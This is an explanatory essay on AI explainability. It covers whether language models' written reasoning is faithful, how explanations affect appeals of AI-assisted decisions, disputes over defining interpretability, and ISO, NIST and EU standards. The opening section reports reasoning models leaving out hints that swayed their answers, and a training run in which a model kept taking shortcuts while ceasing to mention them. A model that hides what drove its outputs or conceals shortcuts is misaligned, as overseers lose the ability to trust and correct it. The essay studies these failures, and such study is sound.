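Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out reasons for their answers, and many produce a long passage of reasoning before they answer. This text can look like an explanation because it is readable and comes from the same system as the answer. Researchers test its faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

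In Anthropic's 2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on the same model and reported 74.8%. It attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A single percentage therefore cannot summarise how faithful a model's reasoning is. Even at the higher rate, the model's reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that a hint had influenced.

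*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than ordinary models do. It suggests that their training, which uses rewards based on fixed rules, may encourage faithful reasoning.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

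Suppose a lender used a language model to assess applications and write the refusal letters. The hint experiments suggest that a letter could leave out something that influenced the decision, so an applicant could not conclude that their postcode played no part just because the letter didn't mention it. Google's experience suggests that if the lender penalised every letter that mentioned a postcode, the model might learn to stop mentioning postcodes while still using them. The lender could test whether the postcode affected a decision by running the same application with a different one, which is essentially how researchers discover that a hint has changed an answer.

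### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation may not improve people's judgement. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose experiment found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. This casts doubt on the argument that a loan officer who can read the formula will know when to overrule it. The officer may focus on the weights and miss an error in the data, such as an income with a missing zero.

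Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that misleading explanations could persuade experts to approve a racially biased model. Greater trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's success, because an explanation can also create harmful, undeserved trust by hiding a reason to distrust the model.

Experience with US credit law is mixed. O'Shaughnessy reports that some analysts think refusal notices rarely give consumers anything they can act on. But an officer of one lender said that the duty to explain makes developers ask whether they are comfortable telling the world what their model relies on. If that is common, explanations could benefit even applicants who never read them, because lenders would drop embarrassing inputs in advance. However, the evidence for this is one officer's remark, and developers who can disguise an input have less reason to drop it.

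### Is it good if fewer people appeal?

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied how explanations affect people who lose. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

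Both kinds of explanation increased trust. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 for those who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

A general description of the system reduced the intention to appeal nearly as much as an account of the particular recommendation did, although only the account could have told people anything about their own case. This matters for the choice between transparency and explanation. Many participants may have responded more to the court's willingness to explain than to what it said. This fits the researchers' finding that a feeling of respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

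Whether a fall in appeals is a good sign depends on which appeals disappear. A court could welcome fewer hopeless ones, because they cost money and prolong disputes. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and 30% of the losing parties appeal when they get no explanation. The table compares this case with two hypothetical kinds of explanation, each of which reduces appeals by a third.

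| | Appeals against 900 correct rulings | Appeals against 100 wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Explanation that helps people judge the ruling | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The court would see the same total in both cases. Compared with no explanation, the reassuring explanation would lead ten more people to accept a wrong ruling, while the informative one would lead 40 more to challenge a wrong ruling. The Dublin figures do not separate sound rulings from unsound ones, so they cannot show which case is closer to the truth. They also measure what people said they would do about an imaginary case.

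*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* values the opportunity to appeal a ruling both because an appeal can correct an error and because the opportunity itself respects the dignity of the person affected. A reassuring explanation might therefore make people feel respected while leaving more errors uncorrected, because fewer people appeal. Courts should treat a fall in appeals as a warning until they know that people still challenge incorrect rulings. They could check by having independent reviewers re-examine a sample of rulings that nobody appealed.

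The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how organisations evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK affected the people whose cases went through them. The evaluations it reviewed covered efficiency and task performance much better than fairness or whether people understood what had happened.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

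An explanation can more easily help an applicant succeed next time than help them show that a refusal was wrong. Researchers call the first aim recourse. It accepts the decision, whereas contesting starts from the possibility that the decision was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods show at most that a model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

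The loan formula refuses an applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job who earns 43,900 euros, but approves someone with the same record who earns 44,000. If two people that similar should get the same result, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. The counterfactual therefore gives the applicant a reason to suspect that the refusal was wrong, but doesn't prove it.

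LIME provides even weaker evidence. Suppose it indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the chance of approval, which makes little sense. The model has probably misjudged some such applications, but the error may be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts sufficient to keep the model's decision the same in most similar cases. They also show that these limits hold even when a person's intuitions about what is reasonable are correct, and intuitions about lending are often wrong.

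Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could, by the lender's own standards, overturn its decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models on the same data by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting weights, and 40 of them approve the applicant. Then 60% of the models are wrong if approval is the correct decision on the available data, and 40% are wrong if refusal is correct. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

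That calculation assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The lender could still object that most of the models refused the loan. Such a result would justify human review more clearly than automatic approval, but the applicant would learn from it how close the decision was to going the other way, which no list of main reasons can show.

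An error in the data is simpler to argue about. If one of the two missed payments on file belongs to somebody else, correcting the record raises the score from −0.7 to 0.3 and the lender should grant the loan. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect such errors. In the loan example, a search for the smallest change may produce a letter saying that 14,000 euros more income would have been enough. This is true, but it gives the applicant no reason to check the missed payments. Sending the applicant a copy of the data that the lender used would be more helpful and no harder.

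Huang and Grote would also let people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues independently recommend similar access. An applicant who spots the wrong payment could then enter the correct number and see the result. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. What-if access also answers this objection, because the results would come from the model itself.

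There is some evidence that people benefit from exploring a system. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explainable systems, which found that interactive adaptation did the most to help people understand how a system worked, but few systems offered it. A lender would want to limit how many questions applicants could ask, to protect its formula. Applicants would also need to know what to ask, and those with an adviser's help would probably use their questions better.

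The last kind of evidence concerns facts that were never part of the model's input. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who can answer a professor's accusation of cheating with early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. If the accusation came from detection software that analyzes only the finished essay, the software's result might have been reasonable given that essay. Querying the software further would not bring the drafts into the decision, so someone at the school would need the authority to read them and withdraw the accusation.

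## How do researchers define explainability and interpretability?

Researchers differ on what counts as an explanation. If a lender refuses someone a loan, some researchers would accept any readable list of reasons as an explanation. Others would first ask whether the list matches how the model works, or whether the applicant understood it. Some papers use the field's two main terms, "explainability" and "interpretability", as synonyms, and others use them as opposites, so people who read across the field can mistake a difference in vocabulary for a disagreement about the evidence.

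### Six definitions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and found two competing ideas behind it. One is transparency, by which Lipton means understanding how a model works, not disclosing it. The other is post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a model's decisions without necessarily showing how it reached them. People can offer only post-hoc explanations of their own decisions, because nobody can follow the workings of a brain. Anyone who says that people are interpretable and neural networks are not is therefore judging people by post-hoc explanation and neural networks by transparency.

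Lipton divides transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of its calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether anyone can prove that training will settle on a single solution. The four-number loan formula is simulatable and decomposable, but Lipton denies that weighted sums are always easier to interpret than neural networks. A formula with hundreds of inputs takes too long to work through, and heavily processed inputs may mean nothing to a reader. Even a clearly labelled weight can mislead, because a model may link vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

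In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability more broadly, as the ability to explain or present something in terms that a person understands. Much of the difficulty then lies in defining "explain", and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a definition in more than 250 social science publications. Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms for how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An explanation is one way to reach that understanding, and it answers a "why" question. Such questions usually have an unspoken alternative, which philosophers call the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed,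 but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. Explaining is also a social act, in which the speaker picks one or two causes to suit what the listener already believes.

Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can follow it directly, and uses "explaining" for what researchers do to black boxes afterwards. Rudin's case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions rests on this distinction. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a short review of the field, presents the distinction as a clear line between two branches of research. In this usage, a model that needs explainability methods isn't interpretable.

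The remaining two definitions depend on who receives the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, makes the audience part of the definition, so a model may be explainable to an engineer but not to a customer. It also adopts Lipton's three levels, but treats simulatability as the highest, which a model can reach only if it meets the other two. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, go further and define explainability as the process that leads recipients to understand, in which they use what they already know to reason about information that reveals something of the model.

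| Source | In the source's words | Question it raises about a loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | "how does the model work?" or "what else can the model tell me?" | Can someone follow the model, or at least learn something useful about the refusal? |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" | Can someone put the refusal into understandable terms? |
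| Miller | "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" | Can the applicant understand what caused the refusal? |
| Rudin | "models that are interpretable in the first place" | Can people follow the model without a separate explanation? |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | at the highest level, "self-contained enough for a human to think and reason about" | Can this particular audience follow the model? |
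| Sokol and Flach | "a process that engenders understanding in a selected group of explainees" | Did the intended readers come to understand? |

### The same words in recent papers

Definitions in papers from the past thirteen months show no sign of converging. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, November 2025) advises teams that build AI for hospitals. When a doctor in intensive care asks which of a patient's characteristics led to a high risk score, the paper calls that a question of interpretability and lists SHAP and LIME among the ways to answer it. It uses "understandability" for how the system works as a whole.

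In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (July 2026) described a system that rates how far people can trust a website. They use "interpretability" for a model's internal mechanics and "explainability" for an after-the-fact reason for one output. The doctor's question therefore now falls under explainability instead of interpretability, and their "interpretability" is roughly what Bakumenko and colleagues call understandability.

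In a third usage, from physics, "interpretability" means understanding a model's structure and "explainability" means connecting that structure to what scientists already know (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, 2026). Suppose a lender's formula added a point for each missed payment instead of subtracting one. The formula would be just as interpretable, since the arithmetic is no harder, but it would be difficult to explain in this sense because it contradicts what lenders know about risk. Gambhir and colleagues also hold that, in general, a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable. Rudin uses the words almost the other way round, applying "explainability" to efforts to explain models that nobody can interpret.

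*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, recognises "behavioural interpretability", which treats the model as a black box and studies only its inputs and outputs. That term would be close to a contradiction in Rudin's vocabulary, which contrasts interpretable models with black boxes.

Other researchers draw no distinction. Beaudouin and colleagues treat the words as synonyms because English dictionaries do. They say that data scientists tend to prefer "interpretability", while policy documents tend to use "explainability". They add that the French word *interprétable* means "that to which one can give a meaning", which might suggest understanding a particular decision. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Gilpin and colleagues instead make interpretability one part of explainability.

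Researchers can change a definition without meaning to when they borrow it. Billa and colleagues call interpretability "ill-defined" and turn to Lipton's three levels for precision. They describe one level, algorithmic transparency, as an open mathematical process from input to output, whereas Lipton was talking about the training algorithm. A published neural network arguably meets their description, since anyone can inspect its calculations, but Lipton gave neural networks as an example of models that lack algorithmic transparency.

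### What the definitions disagree about

Researchers disagree about whether explainability is a property of a model or an act of communication between people. A regulator could certify a property of a lender's model before the lender had received any applications, but nobody could judge an act of communication until somebody had received an explanation. Miller distinguishes the thinking that identifies causes, the statement that results and the conversation that conveys it, and argues that most research on explainable AI deals with identifying causes, which is often the easiest part.

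Researchers also differ on whether they mean explaining a single decision or the whole system. Doshi-Velez and Kim include both, and give a rejected loan application as an example of when someone needs the reasons for a specific decision. They suggest that explaining the whole system is more useful for detecting bias. Even a simple model can be easier to understand in one sense than in the other. A decision tree that asks each applicant ten yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions in total. An applicant could follow their own path in a minute, but few people could keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton concludes that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction.

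Researchers also differ on whether to separate the cause of a decision from its justification. Miller and Górski separate them, but Eldifrawi and colleagues include both under explainability, which they define as providing "a post-hoc (after-the-fact) reason or justification". Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be round, whereas designers made ball bearings round so that they would roll. An applicant refused a loan may likewise want to know how missed payments lowered their score, or what the lender hoped to achieve by counting them.

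Not all researchers require an explanation to be true. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, would accept a plausible story from a service robot that has surprised its user, but want the true reason when the purpose is legal compliance. A refused applicant's situation is much closer to the legal case. Definitions that mention only understanding would allow a refusal letter that is easy to follow but wrong about the model.

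Researchers also disagree about the role of the audience. Rudin sorts models into two groups, regardless of who is looking at them. Sokol and Flach see a continuous spectrum that depends on what the recipient knows. They argue that a small decision tree can produce understanding where a large one does not, even though both are equally open to inspection. Afroogh and colleagues also treat opacity as relative, and separate what is opaque to developers, to subject experts and to ordinary users. Lipton's "reasonable time" is also subjective, though people's limited capacity to calculate restricts how much it can vary.

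Researchers also disagree about how transparency relates to explainability and interpretability. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as part of transparency, and cite Waltl and Vogl as treating transparency as part of explainability. For Mittelstadt, interpretability concerns how a model works or produced an output, while transparency concerns how people designed, tested and governed the system. Sokol and Flach hold that transparency and explainability both reduce opacity, but that only explainability leads to understanding. A proposal to replace transparency with explainability makes sense as Mittelstadt or Sokol and Flach use the terms, but to Beaudouin and colleagues it would mean replacing transparency with one of its parts.

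### Two loan systems and four verdicts

Suppose one lender publishes the formula that gave the applicant a score of −0.7. A second lender refuses the same applicant using a neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters, and sends a Shapley report. The contributions in the report happen to match the formula's: −0.5 for income, −1.5 for missed payments and −0.2 for years in the job, all relative to the average customer.

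| Definition | Published formula | Network with a Shapley report |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable | Interpretable, if three labelled numbers count as understandable terms |
| Rudin | Interpretable | Not interpretable |
| Miller | The cause is easy to find, but nobody has explained it yet | A list of contributions, not yet an explanation |
| Sokol and Flach | Explainable to applicants who understand it | Explainable to applicants who understand it |

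Both lenders can claim to meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, because each has presented its decision in terms that many people could follow. Rudin would accept only the formula, because the other lender's report comes from a separate method and the applicant still cannot follow the network.

Miller's verdict follows from the foil, since the applicant presumably wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it. The Shapley report shows why the applicant scored lower than the average customer. Miller argues that showing someone causes is attribution and not necessarily explanation, because the recipient still has to work out an answer from them. The published formula has the same shortcoming, although an applicant who is good at arithmetic can easily work out the answer. If an employee of the first lender said, "You would have got the loan with only one missed payment,"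 that would be an explanation in Miller's sense.

Sokol and Flach's definition cannot be applied without testing what the recipients understand. An applicant who struggles with decimals may learn nothing from the formula. A data scientist may learn something from the Shapley report, while another reader may wrongly take −0.5 as the amount that a higher income would add to the score.

The choice of definition has commercial consequences. The second lender could cite Bakumenko and colleagues and advertise its network as interpretable, because it reports which inputs drove each decision. A competitor could cite Rudin and call the advertisement false. More experiments on the network wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two companies could agree on everything the network does and still disagree about what "interpretable" means.

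### Why researchers have not agreed

Sokol and Flach list 17 common terms, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking", that authors often use interchangeably without defining them. Definitions spread mostly within a discipline. Bakumenko and colleagues, for example, took theirs from an earlier framework for medicine. Some terms already have an established meaning in another subject. In philosophy of science, as Mittelstadt notes, an explanation is usually a statement about the causes of something, while in machine learning it can be a simplified copy of a model. A philosopher may reasonably not accept such a copy as an explanation.

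People also want interpretability for different reasons, so a definition that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Lipton argues that they ask for it when a model's accuracy score leaves out something they care about. For example, researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as lower risk. This matched the records, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Detecting such a problem requires seeing the model's general patterns, which a refused loan applicant may not need to see. Afroogh and colleagues similarly describe projects called explainable AI that serve users who want reassurance, developers who want to find faults and regulators who want accountability.

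Researchers also have no accepted test for which definition works best. They can rank models by accuracy on the same data, but Doshi-Velez and Kim found that claims of interpretability rested largely on a feeling that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of test. In the most demanding, specialists use explanations in their real work, as when lawyers look for discrimination in loan decisions. A less demanding kind gives ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in matters.

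In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified tasks, people predict a model's output from an explanation. Anyone with the loan formula can do this for any applicant, but the refused applicant's Shapley report is little help in predicting the network's decision about someone else. Only the formula passes this test, although both systems satisfied Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. The Shapley report might do better on a test of whether applicants can name the main reason for their own refusal, because it states that reason.

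Many papers avoid the problem by not testing explanations. Eldifrawi and colleagues say they did not evaluate the quality of the justifications their system writes. Sokol and Flach criticize researchers for judging success by ad hoc measures, and would instead test how much the intended audience understands. This standard is clear, but it assumes their own definition. Someone who agrees with Rudin would still object that an audience can understand a false explanation.

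The disagreement over definitions reflects an older one about what an explanation is. Hempel and Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to deduce it logically from general laws. Harold Kelley later argued that people explain an event by looking for factors that vary with it. Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept either as a theory of everyday explanation, and that most in this area now think anyone who asks why something happened is asking why it happened rather than something else. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity how something came about, without having expected anything else. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may want to know the one difference that would have secured the loan, or may want a full account of how the lender decided.

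Such differences can produce disputes that look technical. Sheh and Monteath traced much of the argument over whether neural networks are explainable to the kind of explanation each side expected. Researchers can explain a network if a list of the inputs that mattered is enough, but the task is much harder if the explanation must also cover how the network used those inputs or how training led it to do so.

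### Does vagueness protect the field from criticism?

Afroogh and colleagues, who want researchers to move beyond explainable AI, write that the loose terminology lets some of the field's "apologists" remain "strategically flexible" when they face criticism. For example, if a critic shows that an explanation does not match the model, a defender could reply that its purpose was to help users understand. If the critic then shows that users misunderstood it, the defender could reply that it helps developers find faults.

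Afroogh and colleagues name nobody and cite no examples in the passage where they make the accusation. The defender's replies could also be sincere, since a method can be bad for one purpose and good for another. LIME, for example, can help developers find a faulty classifier even if it gives loan applicants poor advice. Lipton made a more cautious version of the complaint in 2016 that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He said that claims about interpretability may have a "quasi-scientific character" when the term is ill-defined.

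Critics can also benefit from loose terms. In a glossary they present as provisional, Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as explaining a black box through a second, approximate model or a measure of each variable's importance. This builds their conclusion into the definition, because no such explanation could count as known to be completely faithful, whatever an experiment might show. A defender who cites a counterfactual that someone has checked against the model is using a different definition, not evading the criticism.

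The accusation is therefore plausible, since vague terms make evasion possible, but it is unproven that defenders do this. Lipton advises authors who call a model interpretable to say which definition they mean, and those who offer post-hoc explanations to state a clear objective and show evidence that they have met it. This would make evasion harder for both sides. For example, a defender who had promised to help loan applicants could not later point to the benefits for developers instead.

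### A unified framework from 2026

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts earlier studies into three camps according to how they relate explainability to interpretability. The first camp thinks that an interpretable model is self-explanatory. The second thinks that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations. The third uses the words interchangeably.

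Zhong proposes applying the two words to different activities instead of different kinds of model. Interpretability is how far an observer can derive "a meaningful understanding" from something, such as a model or a report. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable. In the loan example, an analyst interprets the network's behaviour and writes to the applicant, who has to interpret the letter. The applicant may take it to mean something the analyst didn't intend.

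The General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) divides the analyst's work into five roles: interpreting the data, the model and the output, carrying out any post-hoc analysis, and combining the results. It also includes a record of the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim. For a Shapley report, this record could name the group the lender compared the applicant with. Zhong applied the framework to seven families of methods, including counterfactuals, simplified copies of models and explanations written by language models.

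The framework describes how someone produced an explanation but does not assess its quality. Zhong says that fitting a method into the framework does not establish that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them, and that the definitions are not measurement scales. A lender could document every step and still send a misleading letter. Zhong also did the classification alone, using literature chosen for its variety, so other researchers might assign the roles differently.

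The framework is about two months old, so it is too soon to expect much uptake. Earlier attempts suggest it will have to compete for users. Sokol and Flach also tried to give the field a common foundation, but five years later Zhong still found the field's central concepts "remarkably fragmented". Lipton's three levels have probably come closest to a shared vocabulary, since surveys and experiments still use them ten years later. But they describe only how well people can follow a model, and Billa and colleagues' version shows that even these terms have no fixed meaning.

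## Have governments and standards bodies agreed on definitions?

Standards bodies publish shared vocabularies so that a word means the same thing to a supplier, a customer and a regulator. Several official texts now define explainability or describe what it requires. In all of them, an explanation must be understandable to people, but they differ on how explainability relates to interpretability and transparency, and on whether an explanation must report what actually caused the decision.

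### Two definitions from one committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop voluntary standards for use worldwide and have a joint subcommittee on AI. The subcommittee produced *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) as a source of terms for other standards. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, repeats the ISO definition, under which a system is explainable if it can "express important factors" behind its results in terms that people understand. Such an explanation answers the question "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one.

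Three years later the same subcommittee published a different definition in a technical specification, TS 6254, which describes explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). The change matters for the four-number loan formula, which arguably fails the 2022 definition because it produces only a score and expresses no factors. The formula meets the 2025 definition for anyone who can follow the arithmetic, because a note extends explainability to methods that let people interpret a system for themselves.

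The 2025 definition has not replaced the older one. ISO/IEC 12792, a transparency standard published two months after TS 6254, takes its general vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989 and adds no definition of explainability, according to its European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). A company that follows both new documents will therefore find two definitions of explainability from the same subcommittee.

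The definition of transparency has changed too. In 22989 it means that appropriate information about a system "is made available to relevant stakeholders", and TS 6254 replaces "made available" with "communicated". A lender that describes its model on its website has made the information available, but has communicated little to an applicant who never finds the page. Standard 12792 sorts the information into four levels, covering the system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. It also lets organisations weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure, so they decide much of what counts as "appropriate".

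TS 6254 acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term so that companies can apply its guidance whichever word a law uses. It notes that some people call the same concept "interpretability", and does not distinguish the two. But it does define *intrinsic interpretability*, which a model has when its decision process is intelligible from its own structure or content. This is close to what Rudin means by an interpretable model.

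They also split the term "black box" in two, much as Rudin separates secrecy from complexity. A *closed box* is a system from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, and an *opaque box* is one that is not intrinsically interpretable. These terms are more useful than "black box" because disclosure can give outsiders access to a closed box but cannot make an opaque one interpretable.

### How other official bodies use the words

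The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Transparency answers "what happened" in a system, explainability answers "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability answers "why" it made that decision and what the result means to the user.

An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), calls for explainable systems to give evidence or reasons for their outputs. These should be understandable to the intended audience and correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only within the limits of what it was designed for. For example, a lender should not let a model trained only on salaried borrowers score a self-employed applicant in the usual way.

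The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, covers transparency and explainability in a single principle. It asks for "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind a result, where this is feasible and useful, so that people can understand the result and challenge it. The principle is more specific about the purpose of an explanation than the ISO definitions are, but it doesn't distinguish between the two terms.

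EU legislators treat explainability as part of transparency. According to recital 27 of the AI Act, transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and informing them of their rights. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. The Act's list of definitions does not include transparency, traceability or explainability.

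The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses "explanation" more broadly than any of these. Its *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which set out the reasoning behind a particular result, from process-based ones, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. A lender's account of how it tested its model for fairness would be a process-based explanation to the ICO, but would fall under transparency in ISO/IEC 12792.

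| Text | Explainability | Interpretability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | The system can "express important factors" behind its results | No heading of its own | Appropriate information is "made available" |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | An audience can "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" | Not distinguished from explainability, except for "intrinsic interpretability" | Appropriate information is "communicated" |
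| NIST framework (2023) | "How" the system made a decision | "Why" it did so, and what that means to the user | "What happened" |
| OECD principle | Shares a principle with transparency | Not mentioned | Shares a principle with explainability |
| AI Act, recital 27 | Part of transparency | Not mentioned | Includes "traceability and explainability" |

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a more practical guide, IEEE 2894, in 2024. It sorts techniques for explaining AI and describes where to apply them. Companies don't have to adopt its terms, because it is guidance.

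### Which definitions conflict?

ISO and NIST disagree about which term covers why a system made a decision. ISO's 2022 vocabulary assigns "why" to explainability, whereas NIST assigns it to interpretability and uses explainability for "how". A letter that says "We refused you because of two missed payments" therefore falls under explainability in ISO's terms and interpretability in NIST's. A glossary cannot adopt both definitions, but a lender can still do what both bodies want by describing how its model works and giving the applicant the reason. The conflict therefore causes more trouble for people who write contracts and compliance reports than for engineers.

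The relationship between transparency and explainability is harder to reconcile. Suppose a supplier fully documents a neural network's purpose, data and performance, but nobody can explain its individual decisions. Under ISO's definition, the supplier could call the network transparent, since the relevant people have appropriate information. Under recital 27, the network might not be transparent, because the recital includes explainability in transparency. The supplier's best defence would be that little explainability was "appropriate" for this use, and the recital doesn't say how much is.

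The most serious difference is over whether an explanation must give the real reason for a decision. TS 6254 defines an explanation as an expression of a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected it. This is narrower than a legal justification, which must show that the decision was lawful. Suppose a lender's policy allows it to refuse anyone who earns less than 10,000 euros, but its model refuses such an applicant because of missed payments. A letter citing income would count as an explanation under TS 6254, but it would fail NIST's requirement that an explanation reflect the real reason.

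A lender can satisfy both texts by reporting the real reason, so following the stricter rule is safer. TS 6254 is looser because it suggests that explanations for end users should focus on what they can understand and control, even though this may make the explanations less faithful to the system's inner workings. Such an explanation may suit an applicant who only wants to succeed next time, but it could mislead one who wants to contest the refusal.

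TS 6254 includes a check called *behavioural accuracy*, which compares the decisions an explanation would lead people to expect with those the system makes. This would catch many bad explanations, though not the kind that worried Rudin, which matches the system's predictions but gives the wrong reasons for them.

### A review of policy documents up to 2023

Differences like these also appear outside technical standards. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) compared official documents from the EU, the US and the UK with research on explainable AI. They collected the latest versions of government communications, reports, regulations and standards from official websites, starting in 2018. They selected documents by relevance and availability, excluding those that used "explanation" only for accounts people give each other of business conduct. They then identified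 common themes and looked for places where policy had fallen behind research.

They found that policies often relied on "coarse notions and requirements for explanations". This may have been because governments saw explanation mainly as a tool for managing risk, or because there was no agreement on what made an explanation valid or how feasible it was to provide one. NIST's framework, for example, listed explainability and interpretability as characteristics of trustworthy AI but described the terms only roughly and set no specific requirements for different users.

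In Europe, Nannini and colleagues followed the AI Act through its drafts. In September 2022, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed a right to an explanation covering a decision's main parameters and the related input data. The text that member states' representatives presented that November left this out. It also weakened a provision on human oversight, making it possible rather than required to interpret a system's characteristics. Nannini and colleagues concluded that the changes favoured traceability and oversight over people's demands for explanations.

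Britain had produced more detailed guidance for organisations in a 2020 report by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute. The reviewers called it the first comprehensive technical report on explainability from any government, but it did not lead to binding standards.

Nannini and colleagues recommended that regulators address the definition, feasibility and usability of explanations, and make whoever provides an explanation accountable for it. They also had to choose definitions for their own review, using "explainability" to mean the ability to communicate useful information about how a complex algorithm works, and "interpretability" to mean people's ability to understand a system directly. These definitions match neither ISO's nor NIST's.

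The review is good evidence that recent AI policy was vague, but it doesn't measure how vague. Its starting date also excludes some older, more precise rules, such as the 1985 commentary on US credit refusals.

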